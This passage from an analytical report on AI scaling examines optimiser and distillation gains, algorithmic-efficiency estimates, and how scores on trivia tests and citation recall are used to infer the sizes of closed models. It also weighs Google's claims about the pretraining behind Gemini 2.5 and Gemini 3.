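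Kimi Team also changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, using Muon instead of the usual AdamW. AdamW sizes the change to each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid of numbers and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. In the team's earlier experiments, models trained with Muon learned substantially more from the same number of tokens. But in a test model, Muon pushed some of the values that control attention above 1,000, which can make training break down. The team therefore shrank the responsible parameters whenever those values passed 100, and K2's loss then fell without a spike over all 15.5 trillion tokens.

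*LoopTitan* (2026) provides some independent support for Muon. Every model trained with both optimisers had a lower loss under Muon. For one mixture-of-experts model the improvement was about 2.4%, many times the variation between repeated runs. Each model was trained on only 5 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish how much Muon saves at the scale of K2.

The last explanation is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This complicates compute comparisons because the stronger model's training compute does not appear in the new model's budget. DeepSeek distilled reasoning from one of its R1-series models into DeepSeek-V3 during post-training, which took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Alibaba found that training its smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the larger ones gave better results than its full post-training process and took a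 tenth of the chip time.

The hidden compute can be substantial. If Qwen2.5-72B generated a trillion tokens of Qwen3's training text, that would have taken about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of Qwen3-235B's pretraining compute. But training Qwen2.5-72B had already taken about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than all of Qwen3-235B's pretraining. Web text also contains answers copied from other companies' chatbots, and no developer can fully count those answers. Distillation cannot explain how anyone first reaches a new level of capability, so some of the efficiency of smaller models may depend on other people having trained larger ones.

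### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's estimate of a halving every eight months amounts to a nearly threefold saving each year, and its 2024 study put the total saving between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Two studies from late 2025 revised these estimates in opposite directions.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), mostly at MIT, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They swapped components of a small modern model for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects, because the improvements partly overlap.

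Much larger gains came from two changes whose value grows with compute. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and the team extrapolated it to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The second was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. At 2023 compute levels, the two changes accounted for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress for small training runs had been far slower than people assumed, and that developers need to keep increasing compute to benefit from such inventions. If so, an end to scaling would also slow algorithmic progress.

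The main weakness is extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of K2's active parameters. The team accounts for only 3,360 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain. The gap may not be real, because Whitfill (2025), whom the team cites, argues that the original estimate could be about ten times too high. The team also excluded gains from better data, which it thought might be up to threefold, because the estimates were too uncertain. The analysis ends in 2023, so it can't establish how DeepSeek matched Llama 3.1 a year later.

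*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates a much faster rate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. For each level on a combined benchmark index, it identifies the successive models that reached it with the least training compute and fits a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold reduction in compute each year, and the median slope gives 16-fold.

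The author chose the weights subjectively, which is one reason the two figures are so far apart. The analysis also forecasts a 20-fold saving in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A larger problem for the wall debate is that the index scores finished models, so the rate includes gains from post-training, distillation and any longer reasoning at test time. Many of the compute figures for closed models are also guesses. A 60-fold rate could therefore correctly forecast how soon smaller developers catch up while being almost no evidence of how efficiently a base model learns from text.

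The rate of compute savings varies widely depending on which two models are compared. GPT-4 came out 21 months before DeepSeek-V3. At Epoch AI's older rate, the compute needed would have fallen sixfold in that time, which is about the actual ratio of their compute. But DeepSeek-V3 was a much better model, so the true saving must have been larger. DeepSeek-V3 also used a twelfth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. That works out to a saving of more than 300-fold a year, but it mostly reflects differences between the two companies' methods and is a poor basis for forecasts.

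### What more scale bought within one family

The Qwen3 family comes closest to a controlled test of the marginal returns to training compute. Alibaba trained six dense models on the same 36 trillion tokens, so compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. SuperGPQA, in the fourth column, is a broad set of graduate-level questions.

| Base model | Pretraining FLOP | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | MATH |
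|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 24.7% | 15.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 36.8% | 20.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 50.6% | 28.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 56.7% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 61.0% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 65.5% | 39.8% | 61.6% |

Whether the gains from compute shrank depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from about 27 points between the two smallest models to 13 between the two largest. On SuperGPQA, it was about 13 points between the two smallest and 15 between the two largest. On MATH, the dense models stopped improving beyond 14 billion parameters. But Qwen3-235B, trained on the same tokens with less compute than the 32B model, scored 71.8% on MATH, so the test still had room for improvement. Its additional parameters helped where a larger dense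 model had not, even though most of them are inactive for any one token.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give a rougher comparison. The larger one took almost ten times the chip time of the smaller one and, at high effort, scored 80.1% on GPQA against the smaller model's 71.5%. That gain of about 9 points matches the gain between Meta's two Llama 3.1 models for a tenfold increase in compute. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model led by less than 2 points. It has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the rest of the extra chip time must have gone to more tokens, more post-training or less efficient use of the chips.

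Comparing Qwen3 with Qwen2.5 tests the effect of more data. Alibaba doubled the number of training tokens between the two generations and reported that each dense Qwen3 model from 1.7B up roughly matched a Qwen2.5 model about twice its size. The matched models took about the same compute to train, since the newer ones had half the parameters but twice the tokens. Qwen3-32B, for example, took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, against 7.8 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B. Training efficiency therefore did not double, and users mostly gained a smaller model that costs less to run.

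Training also improved somewhat. Both generations used far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio of 20. In that range, the Chinchilla formula predicts a slightly higher loss for Qwen3-32B, which is smaller but trained on more data, than for Qwen2.5-72B. But Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 tests, with its clearest leads in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Alibaba also changed its mixture of training text between generations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more text from the effect of better text.

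### How far the evidence reaches

None of these results extends to the scale at which people claimed to see a wall. The largest run in this section's tables, Qwen2.5-72B's, used about 1/27 of GPT-4.5's estimated compute and 1/59 of Grok 3's. Scores on most tests were still rising with scale below 10^25 FLOP, and methods improved steadily enough that a developer could get a better model without a bigger run. Neither finding shows what happens when someone applies the newer methods to a run a hundred times larger.

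Developers also choose what to disclose. A company that trained a good model cheaply has an incentive to publish its budget, while one whose run disappointed can stay quiet, so the published budgets probably overstate typical efficiency. Scores can be difficult to check even when the budget is public. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released their base models, but Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, and Alibaba withheld the base models of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the base scores Alibaba reported for its two largest Qwen3 models.

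Modest models were still performing strongly at coding in late 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 23 billion active parameters that ranked first or second among such models on most coding and agentic benchmarks and beat versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on some agentic tests. It remained well behind the closed models on expert-level science questions and factual accuracy.

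## Knowledge and factuality tests as a sign of pretraining scale

Small open-weight models caught up with GPT-4.5 on mathematics and coding in 2025, but some stayed behind on factual recall. If recall of obscure facts depends mainly on a model's size, researchers could use trivia questions to roughly estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, and so infer which developers scaled up.

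### Why facts take up parameters

A better training recipe can teach a small model to solve algebra problems it has never seen, but a model can't work out the year in which a provincial museum opened and has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) roughly estimates the storage this takes. If the museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, the right year carries about 9 bits of information, and earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Each such date therefore needs at least two to five parameters, however good the training method. Even small models retain common facts, which appear in the training text thousands of times, while larger models retain progressively rarer ones.

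Knowledge tests should therefore be less sensitive to improvements in method than GPQA, the science test that made GPT-4.5's place on the trend hard to judge. Li compared developers' published scores for open-weight models and found that, among models of the same size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA and 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is based on only 10 models.

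### Accuracy and hallucination rate

OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short questions with one undisputed answer, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified is a smaller version from Google researchers, who removed many wrong reference answers and near-duplicate questions. PersonQA, another OpenAI test, tests knowledge of public facts about people. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers specialist subjects such as law and medicine. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts a refusal as zero.

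Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. OpenAI calculates the "hallucination rate" by dividing wrong answers by all SimpleQA questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The first two columns below come from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4.5, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
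|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |
| o1 | 47.0% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 94% |

GPT-4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o only because it got more questions right. Like GPT-4o, it almost always guessed when it didn't have the answer. How often a model declines to answer depends on post-training, so accuracy is the better sign of scale.

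The models rank on SimpleQA in nearly the reverse of their order in competition mathematics, where o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts, since o1 beat GPT-4o by almost 9 points, but GPT-4.5 beat o1 by another 15 without a long reasoning stage. The size of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is less certain, because OpenAI built SimpleQA mostly from questions that its older models had answered wrongly. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with the plateau claim.

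### Li's 1,400 questions

Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wanted a test that would work on models of every size. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. For the harder tiers, Li drew entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and names from records of computer science researchers, because a language model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. A first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, and a seventh-tier one asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. Questions about researchers ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or an employer. A correct field alone earns half a point.

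Six "landmark" models set the tiers, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question goes into the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it and the second does not. Questions that none of the six can answer go into the seventh tier. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered them and a larger one did not, which usually means the question is ambiguous. A later check for shared names removed 89 more questions and left 1,311.

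Li put the questions to 201 models. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores, with no penalty for wrong answers. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores fit a line:

accuracy = 24.2% + 15.9 points × log10(total parameters in billions)

Every tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points to the score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91), but Li had left out models that very often refuse to answer and models whose post-training had damaged their recall. A fit to 100 open-weight models, made for a different purpose, had an R² of 0.815.

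Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This is plausible because a fact can be stored in an expert that the model rarely uses. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-ran Li's first version in a LessWrong forum post, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and thought the contrast was overstated because most of those models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for a good fit. The typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

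Li also tested whether newer models hold more facts than older ones of the same size. Under the "Densing Law", a published estimate, the parameters needed for a given level of ability halve every 3.5 months, which would raise scores on Li's test by about 15 points a year at fixed size. Between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose about 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +4. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several other specifications, and the 15-point rate failed in all of them. Knowledge per parameter may still be improving slowly, since the upper end of the interval, 4 points a year, is a quarter of the gain from a tenfold increase in size.

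### Scholarly references as a second test

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, reached a similar result with different material. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to rural school dropout prevention, and received 8,913. An automated service compared each field of each reference with public catalogues, and a language model judged the reference's relevance. Because the first author co-founded the service, the other four tested it against human reviewers. Its ratings matched the reviewers' 94.4% of the time, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

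Across 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, quality rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.794). Within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each tenfold increase in size added 22 to 24 points on a 100-point scale. With mixture-of-experts models included, the trend held for total parameters (R² = 0.712). Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B version.

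The explanation that Smith and colleagues favour starts from the observation that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the stored facts interfere with one another. Additional parameters reduce the interference, and frequent mentions in the training text strengthen the signal. They combined the two effects in one formula:

quality = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 × log10(P) + 0.46 × log10(S) − 5.19

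P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The formula explains 60% of the variation across individual pairs of model and topic. The data are correlational, and nobody outside the developers can check how often a topic appears in their training text.

### From a score to a size

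Li estimates the size of a closed model by solving the fitted line for parameter count. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, which is 55.3 points above the constant. Dividing by 15.9 gives 3.48, and 10^3.48 is about 3,000 billion, or 3 trillion parameters. Among the open-weight models, 90% of such estimates were within a factor of 3.2 (equivalent to 8 points of accuracy) of the true size, which gives a range of about 0.9 to 9.6 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty is greater for the largest models, because Li fitted the line to very few models with a trillion parameters or more.

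GPT-4 provides a rough check. Its score of 68.6% implies about 620 billion parameters. Li lists it at 1.8 trillion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If Li's figure is right, the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.9, just inside the band.

The choice of scoring rule moves the estimates as much as the band does. Li's first version took off a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so they should have had negative scores on the hard tiers, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised those scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This flattened the line and pushed up the estimates for the best models. When they corrected the scoring and removed 131 ambiguous or wrong questions, the estimate for GPT-5 fell from 4.1 trillion parameters to 1.3 trillion. Li's current version, which has no penalty for wrong answers, gives 2.0 trillion. In reply, Li said that an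 AI agent had helped produce the paper in about four days, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

### Scores of the 2025 models

The table gives Li's scores for the main models of 2025, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o for comparison. The third column is the approximate share of fifth-tier questions on which the model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer, mostly because it refused to answer. "Thinking" marks versions that reason before answering.

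| Model | Accuracy | Declined on tier 5 | Parameters implied by Li's line | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 1% | 3.0T | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 0% | 2.2T | – |
| Grok 3 | 76.8% | 3% | 2.1T | – |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 7% | 2.0T | – |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.5% | 13% | 2.0T | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 19% | 890B | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 70.7% | 23% | 850B | – |
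| Kimi K2 | 69.2% | 17% | 680B | 1,040B |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.8% | 20% | 640B | 671B |
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 24% | 620B | – |
| GLM-4.5, thinking | 66.8% | 26% | 480B | 355B |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 66.2% | 35% | 440B | – |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 42% | 390B | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 22% | 110B | 117B |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.7% | 42% | 80B | 235B |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 85% | 50B | – |

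The last row can't be right, since Anthropic would hardly have built its flagship with fewer parameters than gpt-oss-120b. Claude Opus 4 declined most of the harder questions, and Li's scoring counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. The same thing happened with Anthropic's Sonnet models. Accuracy fell from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, while refusals on fifth-tier questions rose from 15% to 85%. Letting a model think first can also change how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56.1% without thinking and 70.7% with it, which gives size estimates of 100 billion and 850 billion parameters for the same model.

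Penalizing wrong answers raises the size estimates of cautious models relative to those that guess. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7, a later model that often refuses to answer. With a one-point penalty, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion parameters. It isn't clear which penalty is right, so comparisons between developers with different refusal policies are weak evidence about size.

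Post-training can also suppress recall in other ways, or at least make it harder to measure. Two Hermes models, which another developer fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 405B, score as if they had 22 and 58 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues likewise found gaps of up to 23 points between models with the same number of parameters but different training.

The choice of training text matters about as much. GLM-4.6 has 357 billion parameters but scores like a model with a trillion, while Qwen3-235B scores like one with 80 billion. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions concern computer science researchers, so a developer that trained on more papers, tutorials and code documentation has an advantage that has little to do with scale. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post predicted that the method would increasingly underestimate size, because synthetic text and reinforcement learning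 are better uses of training compute than rare trivia.

Hidden web searches and leaked questions are smaller worries for these models. No model got more than about 28% of the seventh tier right, and a model with access to search should have done much better. Li's questions became public in 2026, after developers had finished training the 2025 models. SimpleQA has been public since October 2024, so leaks could have raised the scores of later models, but GPT-4.5's knowledge cutoff was a year before the test came out.

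### Which 2025 models look larger

Comparisons within one company are the most reliable, provided the models refuse about equally often. The clearest case is xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which scored within 0.2 points of each other although xAI used far more reinforcement learning on Grok 4. This supports xAI's account that it kept pretraining constant between the two, and suggests that a large amount of reasoning training adds few obscure facts.

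GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4.1 and o3 (76.9%). This fits the view that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a base model of GPT-4.1's size and is some evidence against a larger one. GPT-4o scored about 11 points lower, though part of that gap comes from refusals. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, fell to 68.7%, again with more refusals.

Li also compared the models' mistakes, since two separately trained models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the figure was under 10%, about what Li found for models from different companies. OpenAI may therefore have trained a new base model in 2025 without making it larger, but the comparison covers at most a few dozen questions.

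Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, with similar refusal rates. These scores give no sign that Anthropic's best model of late 2025 held more obscure facts than its mid-sized model from February, but with an 8-point margin of error, the models could still differ in size.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the table, but its lead over GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 is too small to mean much. Li's test can't estimate the size of the Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro set the boundary of the sixth tier, so it answered 94% of that tier correctly by construction, and Li thinks the related Flash models benefit too. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro's size comes from AA-Omniscience. In *Evidence that Gemini 3 is very large*, Kellogg quoted Artificial Analysis as finding that accuracy among open-weight models correlated strongly with size, while hallucination rate did not. The firm concluded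 from Gemini 3 Pro's very high accuracy that the model was very large.

That inference has the same weaknesses as Li's, and Google may have better training text for such questions. Some people thought Gemini 3 Pro was small because it ran fast, but Kellogg replied that a sparse mixture of experts can be both large and fast. An outside estimate that Kellogg shared fell from 7.5 to about 5 trillion parameters after its author changed one assumption about the number format Google's chips use.

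A high knowledge score is evidence of many total parameters, which are a poor guide to training compute in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 recall about as much as GPT-4 on Li's test, although they took only about a sixth or a seventh as much compute to train. Grok 3 took about 22 times GPT-4's compute. If xAI divided the increase equally between parameters and tokens, Grok 3 would have 4.7 times as many parameters as GPT-4, and Li's trend line predicts a gain of 10.7 points. The actual gain was 8.2 points, which is close to the trend given the margin of error.

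GPT-4.5 would be the best test, but it is missing from Li's list. The model's lead on SimpleQA is still the main evidence that OpenAI's tenfold scale-up taught it more facts.

### Does knowledge still rise at the same rate?

Li's 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters is an average over four orders of magnitude, and the rate for the largest models is less certain. Zhipu's GLM-5 has about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.7, so Li's rate predicts a gain of 5 points, but it scored only 1.2 points higher with thinking on. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4 Flash and scored 4.3 points higher, compared with a predicted 12. This evidence comes from only two pairs of 2026 models, and V4 Flash scores unusually well for its size.

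Progress on any fixed set of questions is likely to slow somewhat. The best models already answer nearly everything in the first four tiers, so further gains have to come from the last three. For a 405-billion-parameter model, Smith and colleagues' formula predicts a quality of 0.81 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.35 on a topic with 32. Ten times as many parameters would add only 0.14 on climate change but 0.35 on the more obscure topic.

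Those gains require much larger models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give nearer 33 trillion. Either figure is at least 20 times the size of V4 Pro, whereas a model that can search the web could look the references up. Developers may therefore stop enlarging models to store more facts well before recall stops improving with size.

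## Google's account of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Google's researchers know how they trained their models, while outsiders can only infer it from trivia tests and benchmarks. In 2025 the researchers made the strongest claim of any developer that pretraining was still producing gains. But they work for the company that sells the models, and Google has published almost none of the figures outsiders would need to check the claim.

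### Gemini 2.5

In November 2024 Bloomberg's sources said that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. They were probably describing the Gemini 2.0 generation, which Google began releasing the next month. Google released its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), attributed the model's performance to a "significantly enhanced base model" combined with improved post-training. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* pointed out that the company gave no details of either.

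Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gave some details in June. Large mixture-of-experts models tend to become unstable during training, and Google wrote that its progress on this problem brought a "considerable boost in performance straight out of pre-training" over earlier Gemini models. Google had also improved how it removed low-quality and duplicate documents, and had trained on more code from more varied sources.

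If instability held back the earlier models, the 2024 shortfall was at least partly a problem of execution, which is not evidence for the plateau claim. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Google did not say whether the model that disappointed its staff had this instability.

The report is most specific about hardware. Google used several groups of 8,960 of its TPU v5p chips, spread over more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each failure would have stopped training for ten minutes or more, but new software let it resume on the remaining chips after tens of seconds. At three failures an hour, ten-minute stops would waste half the time, while 30-second pauses would waste 2.5%. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Reuters had named hardware breakdowns as one difficulty of very large runs, and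 Google seems to have largely overcome it.

Google wrote only that it used "multiple" groups of v5p chips, which isn't enough to determine the training compute. It rates each chip at 459 trillion operations a second. Two groups running for three months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4, and ten groups would perform about 1.3 × 10^26, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5.

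The published scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it reasons before answering and 1.5 Pro did not. Google had also increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning. It gave no scores for the base models and omitted Gemini 2.0 Pro, the large model of the generation in between, from its comparison.

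### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports a score of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, about twice the 18.8% that Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months earlier. Google's launch post did not mention pretraining. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, explained the improvement in a post on X the same day. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz, Vinyals credited better pretraining and post-training, said the jump from 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any Google had seen, and saw no walls ahead.

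Vinyals did not quantify the jump or say how much of it came from each of the two stages. If he meant only the Gemini series, his comparison goes back only to December 2023, when the series began (Fortune, 2025). It would then leave out any step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is the yardstick for the smaller-step claim.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so Google did a new pretraining run for it. The card has no other informative line about training. It describes a sparse mixture of experts but gives no parameter count, token count or compute. Google credits "developments to the model architecture" for the improvement, but it used almost the same sentence about Gemini 2.5 in June, so the wording is poor evidence of what changed in Gemini 3.

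Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 both have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so newer web pages can't explain the difference between them. Google could still have used more text from the same period, or other sources. The model card lists licensed data, user data and synthetic data among the training data sources.

The European Union's AI Act required Google to file a summary of its training data in July 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) repeated that Gemini 3 Pro was a new model and added that later models in the family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, were based on it. Google thus spread the cost of one run over more than seven months of releases, so the run's value per dollar was higher than Gemini 3 Pro's own price and scores show.

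Nobody audits the filings, and Google's reveals little about scale because companies choose among only three size bands for text. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* lists Gemini 3 Pro in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens, alongside an open model with 3 billion parameters. Training a model that small on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

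### Better pretraining or more of it

Google's statements are about better pretraining, and readers often took them as statements about more pretraining compute. The scaling law shows how the two differ. If k is the compute-equivalent gain from a better recipe, then

L = L0 + A·(kC)^(−a)

A developer can lower the loss by raising C, through more computation, or k, through better methods. Tripling either has the same effect, so the loss alone doesn't show which one the developer raised. Better data complicates this further because it can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss much, as with DeepSeek-V3.

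Many small improvements can combine to give a large k. Suppose a team finds 20 changes, each equivalent to 5% more compute. If their effects multiply, k is 1.05^20, or about 2.7. With an exponent of 0.15, that cuts the reducible error by about 14% without any extra compute. In practice k would be lower because improvements overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, made much the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's *Google’s Jeff Dean on the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers*. He listed algorithms that let developers train larger models with the same compute, then faster hardware, then reinforcement learning and other post-training. An improvement of the first kind would make Gemini 3 larger without a larger training budget.

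How Gemini 3 bears on each wall claim depends on which of the two Google mainly did:

| Claim | If Google mainly used more pretraining compute | If Google mainly used better methods and data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller step | A direct test, once the size of the increase is known | No test, because there was no large scale-up |
| Plateau | Evidence against it | Weak evidence, since more compute might still add little |
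| Shift | Evidence against it, because pretraining runs kept growing | Evidence only that Google kept investing effort in pretraining |
| Slowdown | Evidence against it if the finished model is much better | The same |

Google's researchers named training stability, optimisation, data filtering and architecture as sources of improvement, and the only increase in compute they mentioned was for reinforcement learning. Their account therefore fits the right-hand column better. Google may still have enlarged its pretraining runs without saying so, since it had commercial reasons to keep that secret.

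Tunguz went much further and wrote that Gemini 3 "proves the scaling laws are intact". He also claimed that it has one trillion parameters, the same number as Gemini 2.5. If that is right, the gain did not come from a larger model, and unless Google also trained Gemini 3 on far more tokens, the result is evidence of better methods and has little bearing on scaling.

Better methods do count against one argument for a plateau, Sutskever's point that there is only one internet. According to gdymind's notes from the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Dean was asked whether pretraining data were running out and said he didn't "quite buy it", since Gemini trains on only part of the available video. He said Google spent a lot of time filtering data, partly because text written by weaker models can hurt performance. He also compared pretraining to a zero-sum game, in which more of one kind of data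 leaves less room for others. That suggests Google is shorter of training capacity than of data. But an hour of video may teach a model much less than a good book does, so unused video is only a partial answer to Sutskever.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pretraining for Gemini 3 and was one of the researchers behind Chinchilla, gave an interview to The MAD Podcast in December 2025. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes him as saying "we're really building a system at this point", meaning that the neural network is only one part of the work. He estimated that perhaps 150 to 200 people work on pretraining each day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. He also said his team has a limited budget for complexity, so it often prefers a simpler version of an idea to the best-performing one.

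TeamDay misspells Borgeaud's surname throughout, so its quotations may come from an automatic transcript and their exact wording is uncertain. Its summary ranks the infrastructure, data and evaluation work, taken together, above architecture, whereas Google's model card singles out architecture. Neither source quantifies any contribution. Borgeaud's account suggests that Google did not consider pretraining finished, since it kept so many people working on it.

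Jack Rae led Google's work on thinking models, so he had less reason to praise pretraining. But in *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview about Gemini 2.5 Pro on The Cognitive Revolution, he called the model a "knockout performance" by the pretraining, thinking and post-training teams. Praising colleagues is easy, but he could easily have credited his own team with most of the gain. He also said that the company's internal measures improve smoothly as changes accumulate, and that the public notices only when a model crosses some threshold. This fits the S-curves that benchmark scores tend to follow.

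All of these people know far more than outsiders about how Google trained Gemini, and all of them benefit if others believe that Google's methods work. Vinyals's statement is the weakest evidence, because he made it on launch day and in terms too vague to refute. The technical report deserves more trust, because Google's own engineers would notice if its specific figures were false. However, its most precise figures are about keeping chips running, and the only indication of the size of the pretraining gain is the word "considerable".

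Google could settle much of this by publishing ablations, experiments that remove one change at a time and measure how much performance drops. It could also give the base models of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 the same post-training and compare them. Without such results, the best outside support for Google's account is Gemini 3 Pro's high score on questions about obscure facts, which could come from a larger base model or from better training text.

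Outside estimates of Gemini 3's size differ widely. Tunguz put it at one trillion parameters without giving a source, and Kellogg shared an estimate of about 5 trillion. If Google used the same number of tokens and activated the same fraction of the parameters in either case, the compute would differ fivefold. The smaller figure would suggest that the model's gains came mainly from better methods, while the larger would leave room for a large scale-up. Gemini 3 therefore can't yet settle the smaller-step claim or the plateau claim.

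### Altman's memo about Google

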